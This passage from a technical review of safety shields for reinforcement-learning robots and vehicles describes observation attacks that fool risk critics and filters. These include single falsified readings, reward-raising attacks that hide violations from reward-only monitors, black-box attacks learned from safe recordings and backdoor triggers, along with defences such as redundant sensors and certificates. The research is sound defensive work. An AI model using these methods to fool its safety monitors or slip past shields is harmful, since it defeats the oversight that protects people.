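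How much a patch reduces task performance depends on how often the filter rejects the agent's proposed actions. A perfect filter would never block an agent that already behaves safely, so that agent would lose no performance. An owner can estimate the loss beforehand by running the filter without letting it intervene and counting the actions it would have blocked. If there are few, the patch adds protection with little loss. If there are many, the agent will probably spend much of its time proposing actions that the filter blocks, and further training with the filter in place is likely to recover more performance than any change to the filter's threshold.

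Like the retraining described earlier, this training changes the agent's weights and doesn't help while malware is supplying the proposals. It may also make the agent depend on the filter. Wu and colleagues did not test how dangerous S2C's robots are with the filter switched off.

### The case for training one policy

Joint training avoids disputes between two policies by having only one. The joint methods in the touchdown game did badly, but none of them came with a guarantee against an adversary. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, provide one. Their method, RHC-UCRL, looks for the policy π that solves

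$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_{\bar\pi}J_u(\pi,\bar\pi)\ge b$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the adversary's policy, $J_r$ the expected reward, $J_u$ an expected safety score and b the lowest acceptable score.

The adversary that most reduces reward may not be the one that most reduces safety. In the furnished room, an adversary might block the door, leaving a reward of 0 and a safety score of 10, or shove the robot towards a table, leaving a reward of 8 and a safety score of 4, which is below the required 5. A standard Lagrangian method has a single adversary minimise $J_r+\lambda J_u$. With λ at 1, this sum is 10 for blocking and 12 for shoving, so the adversary blocks the door and the robot is never trained against the shove that breaks the safety requirement.

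Ganguly and colleagues charge only for the shortfall in safety:

$$J_r-\lambda\max(b-J_u,\,0)$$

With λ at 30, blocking gives 0 and shoving gives −22, so the adversary now chooses to shove. A large λ in the standard method would also expose the shove, but it would reward the agent for safety well beyond the requirement and make it needlessly cautious. Under the new rule, an agent that meets the requirement receives no penalty and can put the rest of its effort into the task.

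The software learns a model of how the agent and the adversary together change the state, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Before each episode, it picks the agent's policy by assuming the uncertain parts of the model will turn out well for the agent, and the adversary's policy by assuming they will turn out badly. Assuming the best leads the agent to try promising actions whose effects are uncertain, and the results reduce that uncertainty.

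Ganguly and colleagues prove that, for models that are easy enough to learn, the total reward lost and the total safety shortfall both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average of each per episode shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is much weaker than a perfect filter, because the total shortfall can keep growing. If it grows with the square root of the number of episodes, a hundred times as many episodes produce ten times the shortfall. The safety requirement also applies to an average, so an agent can meet it and still have a rare disaster. The bound also grows exponentially with episode length. If the base is 2, an episode of 50 steps multiplies the bound by about 10¹⁵.

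The experiments used two classic small problems, balancing a pole on a cart and holding a pendulum upright, with an adversary that disturbed the motion. On the cart, RHC-UCRL approached the maximum reward of 500 and kept its cost below the limit of 30, while a version without the safety requirement earned slightly less reward and exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000. On the pendulum, the version without the safety requirement earned more but stayed unsafe. Ganguly and colleagues did not compare their method with a shield, so it is not known which would reduce task performance less against the same adversary.

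Joint training is most useful where violations are undesirable but tolerable. A perfect filter forbids any action that has any chance of failure, however much it would help the task. In the navigation tasks where RECREG lost up to 62% of its return, an agent trained with an adaptive penalty lost between 14% and 38%, but committed roughly 2 to 12 times as many violations as RECREG. That could be a good trade-off for a robot that might scuff a table leg. An owner who fears action attacks would still need a shield, as with a repaired policy.

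## Attacks that deceive the patch

In the tests of AdvEx-RL and xSRL and in the safety games, the attacker changed the agent's actions or pushed the machine, but the patch still received accurate readings. An observation attack falsifies those readings. The task policy, the risk critic and the safety policy usually share one observation, so one false reading can cause errors in all three.

The main experiments on observation attacks tested single policies that learned the task and the safety rules together, so their results apply to a two-policy patch only by inference.

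### One false reading

The braking robot from the first section needs 1.875 metres to take one more half-second step towards the table and still stop. A risk critic might score the proposal to keep going as

$$Q_{\text{risk}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{6(d-1.875)}}$$

where d is the reported distance to the table in metres. The threshold is 0.3, as before.

| True distance | Reported distance | Score | Shield's decision | Result |
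|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.90 | Brake | Stops in time |
| 1.5 m | 2.1 m | 0.21 | Keep going | Collision |
| 3 m | 3 m | 0.001 | Keep going | Safe progress |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0.32 | Brake | Needless delay |

In the second row, a shift of 0.6 metres moves the score below the threshold. Half a second later, the robot is 0.75 metres from the table. Even if the sensor is accurate again by then, full braking only slows the robot to 0.87 metres per second at impact, so the attacker needs just one false reading at the right moment. The last row shows the opposite attack, which could stop a delivery altogether if the attacker repeated it.

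Switching to the safety policy may not help either. If that policy swerves instead of braking, a false reading that shows the table on the robot's right when it is on the left could make the robot swerve into it.

### Attacks that raise the cost or the reward

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, tested two attacks on policies trained to be safe. Both may change each number in the observation by at most δ. The maximum-cost attack looks for the false observation $\tilde s$ that leads the policy to the riskiest action:

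$$\tilde s=\arg\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|\le\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\right]$$

The policy receives $\tilde s$, but the critic scores the action in the true state $s$. The maximum-reward attack differs only in using the critic for task reward.

An attacker can make a safe agent unsafe by helping it earn more reward. Liu and colleagues call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy must be unsafe, because no safe policy earns more than the best one. So if an attacker pushes an optimal safe agent's reward above its normal level, the agent must be breaking the safety limit, even though an operator who monitors only the reward would see an improvement.

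The agents were simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants", trained to run fast along a corridor or to drive in a circle without leaving a safe area. The limit δ was 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for the others. Cost is roughly the number of time steps in violation, and undefended agents averaged less than 5 per episode without an attack. The table gives results under the maximum-reward attack, averaged over five trained policies. Of the two defences, smoothness regularisation penalises a policy for behaving differently when its observation changes slightly, and adversarial training has the agent practise while the attack alters its observations.

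| Task | Undefended reward: before / during attack | Cost: undefended | Cost: smoothness | Cost: adversarial training | Normal reward lost with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, corridor | 561 / 625 | 184 | 12 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone, corridor | 346 / 359 | 79 | 43 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant, corridor | 703 / 714 | 121 | 123 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circle | 447 / 296 | 89 | 94 | 1.7 | 39% |
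| Drone, circle | 707 / 122 | 20 | 20 | 2.4 | 49% |
| Ant, circle | 187 / 232 | 81 | 82 | 3.0 | 34% |

The attack raised the reward in four of the six tasks. In the other two, the reward fell sharply, so an operator would probably have noticed. Adversarial training protected far better than smoothness, though agents trained this way lost 11% to 49% of their normal reward. They were also tested against the attack they had trained on, at the same strength.

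A patched agent could be an easier target for this kind of attack, although none of these studies tested one. To attack a single safe policy, the attacker has to push it back toward the tempting behaviour it has learned to avoid. In a patched agent, the task policy is trained on reward alone and already proposes tempting actions, which only the shield blocks. The attacker then only needs to keep the risk score below the shield's threshold.

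### Attackers who know less

Both of those attacks use the victim's own policy and critics, which an outsider would rarely have. In 2024, Jiang, Liu and Kong at the University of Notre Dame presented an attack that works with different amounts of knowledge. Their longer paper, *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), extends it to more algorithms. The attack first finds an action that would bring the machine closer to a violation, then looks for a small change to the observation that makes the policy choose it. An attacker who doesn't know the policy trains a substitute. One who doesn't know how the machine moves trains an adversary to break the safety rule, much as AdvEx-RL does. In every version, the attacker knows the safety rule and can alter all the sensors.

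The table shows the share of 500 runs at δ = 0.15 that ended in a violation. Without an attack, the share was below 2%.

| Task | Attacker knows policy and dynamics | Attacker knows neither | Best of three earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot avoiding hazards | 74.6% | 38.6% | 11.4% |
| Car in a circle | 90.4% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Electric motor | 46.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| Bicycle | 46.2% | 28.8% | 23.0% |

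The earlier attacks had no access to the policy, so the fair comparison is with the middle column, where the new attack had none either. In that column, the new attack has a large lead only on the point robot, and its leads on the car and the motor could be chance. Jiang and colleagues instead emphasise the contrast between 90.4% and the earlier attacks' results on the car.

They also attacked four standard algorithms, including CPO, that train one policy under a cost limit. With δ at 0.15, the attacker with full knowledge caused violations in 55% to 80% of runs, and the attacker with access to neither the policy nor the dynamics caused them in 18% to 27%. Both of Liu and colleagues' attacks did better than this second attacker in all eight combinations of task and algorithm, even when they used a substitute critic.

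Earlier attacks that only lower the reward were usually weak, since a robot that wanders away from its goal may still be safe. An exception was balancing a pole on a cart, where dropping the pole both lowers the reward and violates safety. With δ at 0.03, a reward-lowering attack succeeded in every run of this task, while the new attack succeeded in 46%.

Jiang and colleagues call their attack stealthy because the false readings make the agent appear at least as close to its goal as it really is. This would fool a monitor that relies on the same readings, but not a person waiting at the goal. When the attacker had full knowledge and δ was 0.15, the attack cut the point robot's rate of reaching its goal from over 95% to under 20%.

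### Learning an attack from safe recordings

A black-box attack from February 2026 needs neither the safety rule nor the victim's policy. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, use 20 recordings of normal, safe operation. The attacker also needs a simulator for the same task and, during the attack, access to the live observations. The method has three learned parts:

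- A model of the machine's movement learns from the recordings.
- A substitute policy learns the task in the simulator.
- A danger score learns to tell the recorded safe states from the states that the substitute visits.

At each step, the attacker looks for a small change to the observation that would steer the substitute towards a state with a high danger score. The real controller then receives the changed observation. The attack works if the real controller reacts much as the substitute would.

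The tests reused four of Liu and colleagues' tasks, with episodes of up to 300 steps. At the largest δ shown for each task, the attack raised average cost from about 1 or less to 125 for the car in a circle, 257 for the car in a corridor, 256 for the drone in a corridor and 55 for the drone in a circle. Across these tasks and a fifth, on a simulated road, the attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and δ. In seven of those 12, it also beat both of Liu and colleagues' attacks, which had access to the victim's critics.

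The attacker can use recordings of an agent other than the victim. When Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different safe policy for the same task, the median damage was almost unchanged, at 1.03 times the original. Withholding one controller's logs therefore gives little protection if someone else has published similar ones.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked segments, but in none of the 20 segments without an attack and none of the five with random noise of the same size. The attack changed the compressed numbers that the robot's software extracts from each camera image, so an attacker would have to break into the software. They did not try to attack the camera itself.

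The simulated road experiment comes closest to testing a patch. Its controller had a filter that adjusted speed after the policy chose an action, and the attack fed false observations to the whole controller, including the filter. Average cost, which counted speeding, rose from 0.01 to 11.9 per episode, while the reward fell by only 4%. A filter that shares the policy's input can evidently let some violations through. But the filter was a speed limiter without a learned safety policy, and Fan and colleagues did not measure how much worse the controller would have done without it.

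An attacker may also be able to choose among several machines that work together. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, falsify the observations of a few agents in a team. Their attack plans for the other agents to react in the safest way available:

$$\max_{a_{\text{attacked}}}\;\min_{v}\;Q_{\text{risk}}(s,\,a_{\text{attacked}},\,a_{\text{others}}+v)$$

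Here v is a limited correction by the other agents. The attack then looks for false observations that produce the chosen actions. Zhu and colleagues report that this attack led to higher safety costs than earlier attacks, while the team's reward stayed about the same.

They also prove an upper bound on the extra cost that is proportional to δ and to the square of the number of attacked agents, though actual damage may grow more slowly. If each robot in a team had its own patch, an attack on one robot's sensors might leave the other patches working, but these experiments used policies without patches.

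### Which kind of training protects a policy

When Fan and colleagues ran their attack on defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released, the ranking of the defences reversed. The table compares the average costs for the car in a circle under the maximum-reward attack with δ at 0.05 (first results column) and the attack learned from recordings with δ at 0.10 (second).

| Defence | Maximum-reward attack | Attack from recordings |
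|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 97 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-reward attack | 1.7 | 67 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-cost attack | 9.0 | 65 |
| Smoothness, original version | 94 | 56 |
| Smoothness, maximum-cost attack | 88 | 0.8 |
| Smoothness, maximum-reward attack | 84 | 31 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that smoothness helps and that adversarial training is inconsistent. But none of the defences did well against both attacks. The defence with a cost of 0.8 against one attack had a cost of 88 against the other, which was run at half the strength. A low cost may therefore only mean that the attack missed the policy's weakness.

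The test conditions could explain part of the difference. Fan and colleagues attacked one trained policy per defence, while Liu and colleagues averaged over five. The larger δ also probably exceeded the range used to train the defended policies. This may explain why adversarial training failed, but smoothness training used the same range.

On the drone in a corridor, the adversarially trained policies did worse than the undefended one, with costs of 108 and 210 compared with 66. The best smoothness version had no violations, but Fan and colleagues report a normal reward of only 553 with smoothness, compared with 1,137 without a defence.

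Driving more slowly was a surprisingly good defence. The slower cars, trained with another algorithm, FOCOPS, earned 7% to 15% less than the normal reward in the corridor and had no violations with δ up to 0.10. At a δ of 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car. Adding noise to the published recordings was much less reliable, and in some tests it made the attack stronger.

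*TCRL* (2026) trains against attacks that coordinate false readings over time. It argues that defences that consider each step separately can choose an action that is safe now but leads to a vulnerable state. A patch could have the same weakness, because a series of small errors could bring the robot too close to the table before any single reading looks wrong.

The same training could in principle protect a risk critic. The designer would feed it falsified observations during training and label them with the true danger. If the attacker can shift the distance reading by 0.6 metres, the true distance may be only 1.5 metres when the reading is 2.1. To allow for the largest shift, the critic would have to trigger braking at a reported distance of about 2.6 metres instead of 2.0. The robot would then lose time near every table, even when no one was attacking it. None of these studies trained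 a patch's critic this way.

### Backdoors planted during training

A backdoored policy can be dangerous even when every sensor is accurate. In *PNAct*'s experiments, the trigger was a particular arrangement of ordinary objects in the scene. The policy learned to imitate a safe policy normally and a reckless one when the trigger was present, so its task reward usually rose along with the danger when the trigger appeared.

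The tests covered three simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. In one of the clearer results, the trigger raised the average cost from 22.9 to 55.2 and the reward from 21.0 to 24.3. Ordinary policies showed no comparable change when the objects were in the trigger arrangement, so the effect came from the training.

*PNAct* counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger pushed the average cost above the limit without lowering the reward, and the policy stayed within the limit when the trigger was absent. The attack succeeded in 40 of 45 settings, but these criteria can be easy to meet. In one success, the average cost was 24.99 without the trigger and 25.78 with it, although individual episodes varied by about 30. Four of the five failures occurred when the trigger appeared least often in training.

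*PNAct* found no existing defence designed for backdoors that raise safety costs. Earlier methods look for triggers that lower the reward, or for signs of poisoned data that this attack does not leave. A patch from an independent supplier might block the reckless action, since the sensors report the objects' true positions. *PNAct* attacked single policies, so this is an inference.

### Sensors for the patch

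An independent sensor is the most direct defence against false observations. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) cite a study of stealthy sensor attacks that deactivate safety filters, and an earlier design that gives a secondary controller sensors the attacker cannot reach. They instead assume that the attacker can control any of the sensors, up to a fixed number, and that the rest have only limited noise.

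Their filter compares recent readings and commands with a model of how the machine moves. It tries every possible group of honest sensors and works out which states fit that group's readings. Each state x that survives is plausible. The filter then makes the smallest correction to the proposed command that satisfies

$$h(x_{\text{next}})\ge\kappa\,h(x)\quad\text{for every plausible state } x$$

where h is the safety margin and κ is the share of it that must survive the step, as in the smallest-correction rule described earlier.

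Suppose the robot has two distance sensors and at most one is false. One reports 1.5 metres and the other 2.7. Their average is 2.1 metres, at which the critic from the first example would let the robot keep going. A filter that considers both distances plausible makes it brake, because continuing would be fatal at 1.5 metres. The comparison with past movement also helps, since it exposes a reading that jumps by a metre when the robot has moved only 0.75 metres, but it can miss a constant offset.

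This defence prevents collisions better than it prevents delays. If the table is 3 metres away and the attacked sensor reports 1.5, the robot brakes unnecessarily. Two sensors of the same kind may also fail together. A single false satellite signal could corrupt the readings from both of a drone's positioning receivers, which would break the assumption that only one is under attack.

Tan and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe if the filter can always find a suitable command. That condition is hard to check. Two plausible states may require opposite commands, and under some attacks no command is safe in every plausible state. In their drone tests, the filter commanded the drone to stop and hover when no such command existed.

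The drone had two copies of each horizontal position and speed reading. In simulation and real flights, the filter kept the drone inside a permitted area during sensor attacks, while the unprotected drone left its safe region. This is direct evidence that a safety filter attached to an existing controller can withstand false readings. However, the filter relies on a model of the drone's motion and has no learned risk critic or safety policy.

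*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, handles attacks so severe that the true state cannot be identified. The group's *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to machines with more complicated motion and includes a simulation of a vehicle with some compromised sensors.

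### What a certificate covers

Testing can only show that certain attacks failed. A certificate proves that no attack within stated limits can succeed. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, calculate such a limit for a simulated car. One of its neural networks estimates the positions of other vehicles from an image, and another chooses an action from those estimates. The procedure is:

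1. Choose a small δ and find every action the policy might take if an attacker changed the image by up to δ.
2. Simulate each of those actions, then repeat the first step from each resulting state until the time horizon.
3. If no path reaches an unsafe state, certify this δ and try a larger one.

The calculation may include actions that no attack can produce, so the true limit can be higher than the certified one. Exploring every sequence of actions would soon become impossible, but small changes to the image leave the policy few possible actions. In the tests, the procedure had to explore less than 5% of the full tree.

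| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| A known starting state | Other starting states |
| The next 5, 10 or 15 steps | Anything later |
| Any pattern of changes that alters each pixel by at most δ | A printed pattern, a hidden object or a replaced image |
| Movement that the simulator reproduces | A wet road or unexpected behaviour by other drivers |

The agents, which were also single policies, trained against changes of one to three brightness levels out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. Policies with no adversarial training, or with a standard form of it, got no meaningful certificates. The method that best balanced reward and certified safety trained the whole policy against attacks and also trained its position estimates separately.

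The starting state matters because it determines where the robot is when it must decide whether to brake. In the first example, the robot must brake at 1.5 metres, and a false reading has to add at least 0.52 metres to stop it from braking. If the robot had started 0.35 metres further back, it would decide at 1.85 metres, where adding 0.17 metres is enough. An attacker could also use an earlier false reading to make the robot brake briefly and arrive at a less favourable distance. A certificate for the whole run must therefore cover every branch.

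Liu and colleagues bound the extra cost instead of certifying that there will be none. If the attacker changes one observation, the expected cost rises by at most

$$2L\delta\left(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

when each violation costs at most 1. L measures how sharply the policy's behaviour changes with its observation, and $p_s$ is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step. Liu and colleagues infer from $p_s$ that an agent should keep its distance from danger. That is sensible advice, but with γ at 0.99 the second term is 99 and $p_s$ is at most 1, so keeping away hardly changes the bound. A smoother policy reduces it much more.

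A similar calculation could certify a single decision by a shield. If the risk score changes by at most K per metre of error in the reading, the shield will block a proposed action whenever

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)-K\delta>\varepsilon$$

The critic in the first example has a K of 1.5, so its score, which is 0.9 for the true state, stays above the threshold of 0.3 for any error smaller than 0.4 metres. This is a cautious estimate, as the actual limit is 0.52 metres. The calculation assumes that the critic is right about the true state. It doesn't cover the safety policy, which could still swerve the wrong way because of the same false reading.
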